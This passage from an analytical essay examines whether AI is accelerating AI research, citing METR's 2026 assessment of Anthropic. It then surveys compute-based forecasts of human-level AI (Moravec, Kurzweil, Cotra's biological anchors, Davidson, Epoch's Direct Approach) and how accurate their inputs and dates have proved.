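This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Ho's best guess, writing for Epoch AI, is tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent estimate. Ho points out that earlier analyses probably used rates that were too low and so understated the likelihood of a self-sustaining loop.

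The main objection is that AI can supply more researchers but not more chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. The table compares two simple assumptions, with experimental compute fixed at 1. In the middle column, progress is √(labour × compute). In the last column, it is 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), so each input is of little use without the other.

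| Research labour | Progress if labour can partly replace compute | Progress if each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.998 |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to test which assumption is closer to the truth. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their results were inconclusive. Compute could also limit progress because some inventions help only in larger training runs. Some improvements are also inherently limited. If a program already uses a chip at half its full speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

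One reply is that researchers can get more out of each experiment. In a comparison Anthropic published, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, since a tenfold gain in efficiency lets researchers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. But that reduction disappears if each new generation of models needs larger experiments, and nobody has established whether this is the case.

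### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

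Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do.

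Outsiders also cannot check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did cause most of the speed-up, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better software, so tripling the rate through labour alone would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas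 getting harder to find, Cotra guesses about ten times, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic staff informally report.

That calculation assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that counting this brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50 percent. The paper models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55 percent to METR's 80 percent would reduce AI's share to about 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because compute for experiments is a separate input. However,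 if Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, a counterfactual comparison would still attribute most of the speed-up to AI, since the compute would not have been added without it.

A different explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt reinforcement learning on a large scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not double in speed until late 2025. The two speed-ups may have had the same cause, in which case Anthropic's was a single step and not the start of a loop. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the delay still needs explaining.

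Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so its record cannot show what would happen if compute stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes testing this directly by having a company randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets. A simpler version would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, automated researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments.

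## Forecasting human-level AI from a compute requirement

If compute drives much of AI progress, it might also help predict when AI will match people. The usual argument has three premises. Training a human-level AI takes some amount of effective compute, X. Developers can afford an amount A today, and that amount grows r-fold a year. Compute is the last thing missing, so somebody trains the system soon after it becomes affordable. Human-level AI then arrives when A reaches X, which takes

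years = log(X/A) / log(r).

| Gap (X/A) | Years at 2-fold growth | Years at 3-fold growth | Years at 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| A million | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| A trillion | 40 | 25 | 12 |

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement X, so changing X affects it relatively little. If compute grows threefold a year, making X ten times larger adds only about two years. An error in the growth rate, however, scales the whole wait.

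### Compute to run a mind

The early forecasts estimated the speed of computer needed to run a mind, in operations per second, not the total compute needed to train one. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that engineers could most easily compare with a program. In a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used a figure ten times lower and expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2010.

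The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020. He thought the software would take longer, and predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029.

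Neither number accounts for how the machine would learn. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second for the brain and points out that ten rented Nvidia A100 chips could supply it for about $10 an hour. Many people could afford that, but they would have no human-level AI to run on the chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Moravec went wrong by leaving out the training phase, according to Scott Alexander's account in *Bio Anchors* (2022).

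The compute requirement is much larger when it includes training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. If the evolution that shaped the brain also counts as training, the total is many orders of magnitude higher.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra first estimated how much compute would have been enough to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had a few years to design the training run. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford that much. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines TAI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and more specifically as software that makes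 the economy grow ten times as fast.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra compared it with several biological quantities, or "anchors", and gave each a probability of being the right comparison. Three of them use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. In neural networks of the time, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

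training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the compute per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, with α around 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

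Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns new video games as fast as a person. She assumes a network larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10^11, P at 3 × 10^9 and K at 1,700. Each training example is an hour of play, so H is 3,600 seconds. Training the model would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020, so it was unsurprising that nobody had trained one.

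H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that natural selection improved over generations lasting months or years. If training has to select for the same ability, each example could also last months or years. But developers might avoid this by imitating experts, by rewarding actions that people expect to have good results later, or by training a model on short steps of reasoning and chaining them together. Cotra therefore considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

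The other three anchors work differently:

- The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact.
- The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP of a brain growing up and multiplies it by 1,000, because neural networks learn far less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job.
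- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors' populations. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each doing as much as a tiny worm, or 10^4 FLOP a second. Over the 10^16 seconds or so since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
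| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

These figures come from the report itself, and some summaries differ. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, for example, gives the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent. Each median comes from a very wide distribution, so it does not exactly match the formula's result for central values of the inputs.

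Cotra also ruled out low compute requirements. She argued that if 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP zero probability and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

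### From the requirement to a date

Epoch AI summarises the three further assumptions Cotra made to turn the requirement into a date. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra capped the total reduction from better algorithms at 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and at 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

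Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.3 to 2.6 a year after 2025. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement therefore delays the projected date by about two and a half years while the trends last. This let Cotra produce a usable distribution of dates despite uncertainty of more than 20 orders of magnitude in the requirement.

Under the model, transformative AI had a 10 percent chance of being affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if the requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor. Hadshar, comparing the report's inputs with other forecasts, notes that Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by August 2022. By 2026, Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*).

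### What counts as enough compute

People who argued over these forecasts often meant different things by "enough" compute. An amount can be sufficient with known methods, so that a developer who could afford it would know roughly how to build human-level AI. It can be sufficient with some method, perhaps one nobody has found. Or it can be necessary, so that no method would work with less.

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the compute of a human brain, which is enough for human-level intelligence with some method, because the brain achieves it with that amount. Cotra estimated the least compute that would be enough with 2020 methods. Neither approach shows that the estimated amount is necessary. If Cotra's requirement is right and only compute is missing, her model gives a latest date for human-level AI. Estimating an earliest date would require knowing the least compute any future method could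 need, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. The 10^24 FLOP of a human childhood doesn't establish this minimum, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, and an artificial learner might be more efficient than a child.

Yudkowsky's main objection, in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, is that the brain does not constrain artificial designs at all. He argues that brains and programs use computation so differently that we learn nothing by matching their totals. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would try to date human-level AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find quite different methods, and Alexander reports that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He thinks training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and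 childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience, and that new methods move it towards childhood.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerns assumptions the report does not make. Cotra claimed only that training one enormous model with 2020 methods would probably produce transformative AI if developers could afford it, not that they would build it this way. Cheaper methods would bring the date forward, so Karnofsky treats the anchors as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

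I think that reply works for the upper bound but not for the median, which Cotra and many readers treated as a best guess.

 

The brain also matters less to the forecast than Yudkowsky's objection suggests. Larger models need more examples, so a model ten times the assumed size would take about 60 times as much compute to train, which adds four or five years at Cotra's growth rates. The horizon length, which has little to do with how fast a brain computes, ranges from one second to a billion seconds. That range of nine orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by more than 20 years.

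Nostalgebraist objected that, despite the report's detail, its conclusion rests on a few weakly supported inputs. The horizon length is the clearest example. Cotra considers a model for which a fraction q of training goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nothing known in 2020 favoured either value, yet the choice between them changes the forecast date by about 13 years.

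The growth rates were also weakly supported. Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that, by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Changing the inputs gives very different dates for human-level AI. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adjusts Cotra's code and gets a median of 2030 or earlier. Cotra's own conservative settings, which assume slower and more limited hardware improvement, give a median of about 2100.

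In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky accepts that the method needs many uncertain estimates, but argues that almost every version of it still makes transformative AI likely this century. The range from 2030 to 2100 supports this much weaker claim better than it supports a median of 2052.

Other critics thought the forecast too early because they doubted that trial-and-error training could ever produce human reasoning, however much compute it used. Karnofsky replies that these critics had failed to predict which tasks AI would be unable to do, and that researchers would have decades to find any missing breakthrough. He is more concerned that developers also have to give the model a huge number of attempts at the task they care about, which could be prohibitively difficult for something like scientific research. In that case developers would need more than compute, and the forecast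 would be wrong even if its compute requirement were right.

### Adding automated research

Unlike Cotra's trends, those in Davidson's 2023 model speed up as AI improves. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks, and 10^32 FLOP would be enough for a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value.

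At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can do. It then adds the AI's labour to software and chip research and to the wider economy, which raises the effective compute available at the next step. If AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Plentiful AI labour can raise output up to fourfold more, until the tasks still done by people limit it. With Davidson's best guesses, AI takes about 5 years to go from being able to do a fifth of tasks to all of them, compared with about 12 years without this feedback.

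Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and got a median of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. Cotra's framework gave 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. Faster growth in spending accounts for part of the difference. Davidson's comparison of three cases shows that the feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the training requirement.

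| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

A million-fold increase in the compute requirement delays the forecast date of human-level AI by 19 years in Cotra's framework and by 12 in Davidson's. Davidson assumed that a harder final goal also means a wider gap between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so useful AI has more time to speed up research.

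The model also connects the compute needed to train an AI with the compute needed to run it. By the time somebody could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough chips to run around 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI. Developers might instead train a weaker AI and run it for much longer on each problem. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and bring the date of human-level AI forward by about five years.

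These results still depend on Cotra's premise that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020. The model also leaves out shortages of data and delays in putting AI to use. Davidson reran it with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, and the median date moved to 2033.

### A requirement from scaling laws

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI in 2023, estimates the compute requirement from the scaling law for language models rather than from the brain. A model whose loss reached E, the loss of an ideal predictor, would write text that nobody could distinguish from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model that could do this over the length of a scientific paper could do the work of a scientist.

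The gap between a model's loss and E determines how quickly a judge can tell the model's text from human text. On average, each token gives an ideal judge that much evidence, and the judge needs about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9) to become 90 percent sure. With the corrected constants given earlier, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has a loss 0.061 above E, so an ideal judge would need about 36 tokens. People need more, and Epoch AI guessed about 53 times as many, or roughly 1,900 tokens.

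Epoch AI assumed that a transformative model must sustain text for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint near 21,000. Reaching that midpoint requires cutting the remaining gap in loss to about one-eleventh of its size. Each halving takes about 49 times the compute, so the requirement is roughly 10^32 FLOP. This calculation is simplified, whereas Epoch AI's model draws every input from a distribution and uses the scaling law's original constants.

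Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because a model may not have to imitate people perfectly to do their work, and somebody may find a way to automate reasoning with less compute. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied the distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP would become 10^30.

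Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, this gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. Epoch AI warned that these dates came from an extrapolation and did not represent the authors' overall view. It revised the model several times between July 2023 and January 2024, changing the rates of investment and algorithmic progress as well as the adjustment for the upper bound.

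The Direct Approach uses measured scaling laws instead of estimates based on the brain, but several of its other inputs are guesses. The factor of 53 came from a poll of Epoch AI staff, and its 70 percent range runs from about 10 to 290. The scaling law also describes text from the internet, where most tokens are easy to predict. A scientific paper can depend on a few hard steps that contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so a model could come very close to E and still get those steps wrong.

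## How accurate the compute-based forecasts have been

A compute-based forecast can be wrong about its inputs, how much compute human-level AI requires, or when it will arrive. The inputs are hardware prices, spending on training and the rate of software progress, and enough time has passed to check most of them. The compute requirement is much harder to check, because nobody has built human-level AI and measured the FLOP it took. Only the earliest forecasts predicted dates that have already passed.

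### Hardware on the scale of a brain

Moravec was roughly right about hardware. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, and Japan's Earth Simulator did so in 2002. He later expected cheap machines to reach 10^14 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card from 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and more than 10^14 at lower precision.

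Kurzweil was much too optimistic about prices. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2020. At the price of Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released that year, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 1/500 of his forecast. In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortfall was still about 100-fold. If computing performance per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, a 500-fold gap will take 15 years to close.

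Human-level AI did not arrive when supercomputers reached the speeds that Moravec and Kurzweil estimated it would need. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's in 2013. AlexNet, an image classifier far short of human-level AI, came seven years after Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second left out the computation needed for training, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or about 7.4 × 10^10 operations, so a machine of that speed could produce roughly 1,350 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. Training the model on the same machine would take about 1,000 years. Moravec's figure was therefore plausible for running a capable AI but useless for predicting when one would be built. Kurzweil's separate prediction, that a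 machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, is still open and looks far better than his hardware forecast.

### Cotra's inputs and the forecasting tournament

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices did well up to 2025. In 2020 she expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The largest known run of that year, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

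Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a run of similar size, cost about $400 million, or nearly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Developers spent less than half of what Cotra expected, but each dollar bought more than twice as much compute as expected, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

Cotra badly underestimated software progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given capability would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates a threefold yearly improvement for pretraining. She started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured on AlexNet and from an older survey of other fields. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test than on something as vague as transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her forecast would have been about 1.7-fold a year, so the adjustment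 accounts for about 30 percent of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from her choice of evidence, since AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting tournament, brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's corresponding inputs. The last column below uses Epoch AI's estimates.

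| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million (GPT-4.5, early 2025) |
| Time for spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years after 2025 | 8.4 years | about 7 months |
| Time for compute prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | about 1.7 years |
| Time for required compute to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

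The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra did in 2020 and still did much worse on spending. By 2023 developers had spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and one team reported that five of its eight members had used faulty hardware price data. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on software, although their question concerned only image recognition.

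With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050, mostly because they expected spending to grow and hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. The evidence so far contradicts both predictions. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate. The superforecasters probably would not have accepted it, since they gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070 when asked directly, whereas the model with their inputs gives about 35 percent.

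### Whether one wrong input explains the miss

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right but that her bad estimate of software progress ruined the forecast. His numbers come from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model.

Crox puts the yearly growth of effective compute at 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in reality, while Alexander gives 3.6-fold as the expected growth and 10.7-fold as the observed growth. The lower expected figure seems more reliable because it agrees with the 2.3- to 2.6-fold growth that Cotra's trends give after 2025. Alexander also uses 3.6-fold for the observed growth of physical compute, so he may have mixed up two numbers.

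The difference matters because the forecasts had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, from the compute used in 2020 training runs to the compute that human-level AI was expected to need.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Expected, according to Crox | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Expected, according to Alexander | 22 |
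| 5.8-fold | Crox's expected rate, with only software corrected | 16 |
| 10.7-fold | Observed, according to Alexander | 12 |
| 12-fold | Observed, according to Crox | 11 |

Correcting software alone, from 1.3-fold to threefold, removes 14 of the 19 years between Crox's two rates, and correcting physical compute alone, from about twofold to fourfold, removes 13. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 53 percent of the error and compute for 47 percent. Software's share would be 77 percent with Alexander's figures, so the conclusion that no single input explains the error depends partly on the number that may be a mix-up.

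The error in Cotra's compute forecast concerns the future more than the past. She expected training compute to grow about fivefold a year until 2025, which it did, and then only about 1.9-fold a year as spending slowed. The predicted slowdown has had less than two years to appear, and developers have published too little since early 2025 to rule it out. If growth slows soon, Alexander's verdict will look more accurate than it does now.

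Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox in fact changed the model's growth in compute and software, and also lowered its compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive version | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New compute requirement only | 2032 |
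| Both changes | late 2028 |

The 2030 date is Crox's average over several scenarios, some of which allow for slower growth as training becomes too expensive. Replacing the growth rates alone moves the date by about five years, and lowering the requirement alone moves it by eight, so no single wrong input explains the whole correction.

The new requirement is also a guess. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent, and estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. Crox then used Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent of tasks to all of them takes a million times as much effective compute. If the 2.5 percent figure is badly wrong, the forecast date will be too. Crox set the requirement after seeing what AI could do in 2024, so it is unsurprising that the result matches what people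 in the field now expect.

Nobody can test the 2030 date yet, but the model already seems to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. In Crox's central scenario, there is barely any speedup before 2028. METR's assessment suggests that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably in 2026, though that is only one company.

The size of Cotra's software error depends on the rate of software progress, which researchers still dispute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about 17 years with 1.3-fold annual software progress, 11 years with threefold, and seven and a half with tenfold, Anson Ho's best guess for the rate. The lowest rate matches one guess for the core learning algorithm alone, so Cotra was roughly right if only that counts. But better data should count too, because it brings the date forward just as much. If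 some software gains appear only as training runs grow, a forecaster who expects slow growth in compute should also expect slow software progress.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for compute prices and software requirements as fixed numbers instead of distributions. This criticism holds whichever rate is right. Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude, but her headline probabilities included no uncertainty about how fast developers would reach it. Changing software progress from 1.3-fold to threefold shortens a 30-year wait to 16 years, so a range that included both would have put much more probability on early dates than the published model, which gave about 8 percent by 2030.

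### What can be said about the compute requirement

The compute used so far can at least be compared with Cotra's anchors. Her compute requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP first has to be multiplied by the efficiency gained from five years of software progress.

| Software progress a year | Effective compute of Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Anchors whose median it passes |
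|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10^27 | none |
| 3-fold | 1 × 10^29 | lifetime |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10^31 | lifetime and short horizon |

AI has not made the economy grow ten times as fast, which was Cotra's test for transformative AI. At threefold a year, this counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of only 5 percent. At tenfold a year, it also counts against the short-horizon anchor. However, the distributions are wide, so passing an anchor's median does not refute it. The other anchors remain untested at any of these rates.

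Cotra's 100-fold cap on software gains for those two anchors already looks too low. Gains of threefold a year would have exceeded it in a little over four years.

Alexander tries to judge the anchors using METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours, so Alexander rules out the seconds-long anchor. Alexander also doubts that human-level AI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most long projects into shorter ones.

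Cotra's horizon and METR's horizon are different quantities. Cotra's is how long feedback takes during training, while METR's is the length of task the finished model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model trained mostly on predicting the next word, with a training horizon of about a second, might still complete a task that takes a person all day. If it can, the short-horizon anchor becomes more plausible.

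Recent measurements suggest that something like this has happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Reinforcement learning on longer problems contributed to this, so the training horizon was sometimes longer than a second, but it was far shorter than a year.

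The evidence is weaker for work that a program cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra meant the longer horizons for skills whose results take a long time to show, and those skills may still need far more training compute.

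The exact horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) said in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

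Real work may be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected horizons, meaning the length of tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

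### The dates

Cotra's median forecast of 2050 can't be judged yet, and people who follow AI closely disagree about whether it will prove wrong. Alexander has dismissed it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that a demanding kind of human-level AI exists. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80 percent likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it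 happens after 2065. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, their median would be in the late 2050s, slightly later than the 2052 that Cotra's model gave.

This agreement is only weak evidence that Cotra was right, since a survey is another forecast and the definitions differ. The panel's shorter-term forecasts are another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and experts expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads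 of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Cotra has had the same trouble with shorter forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is close to her January forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

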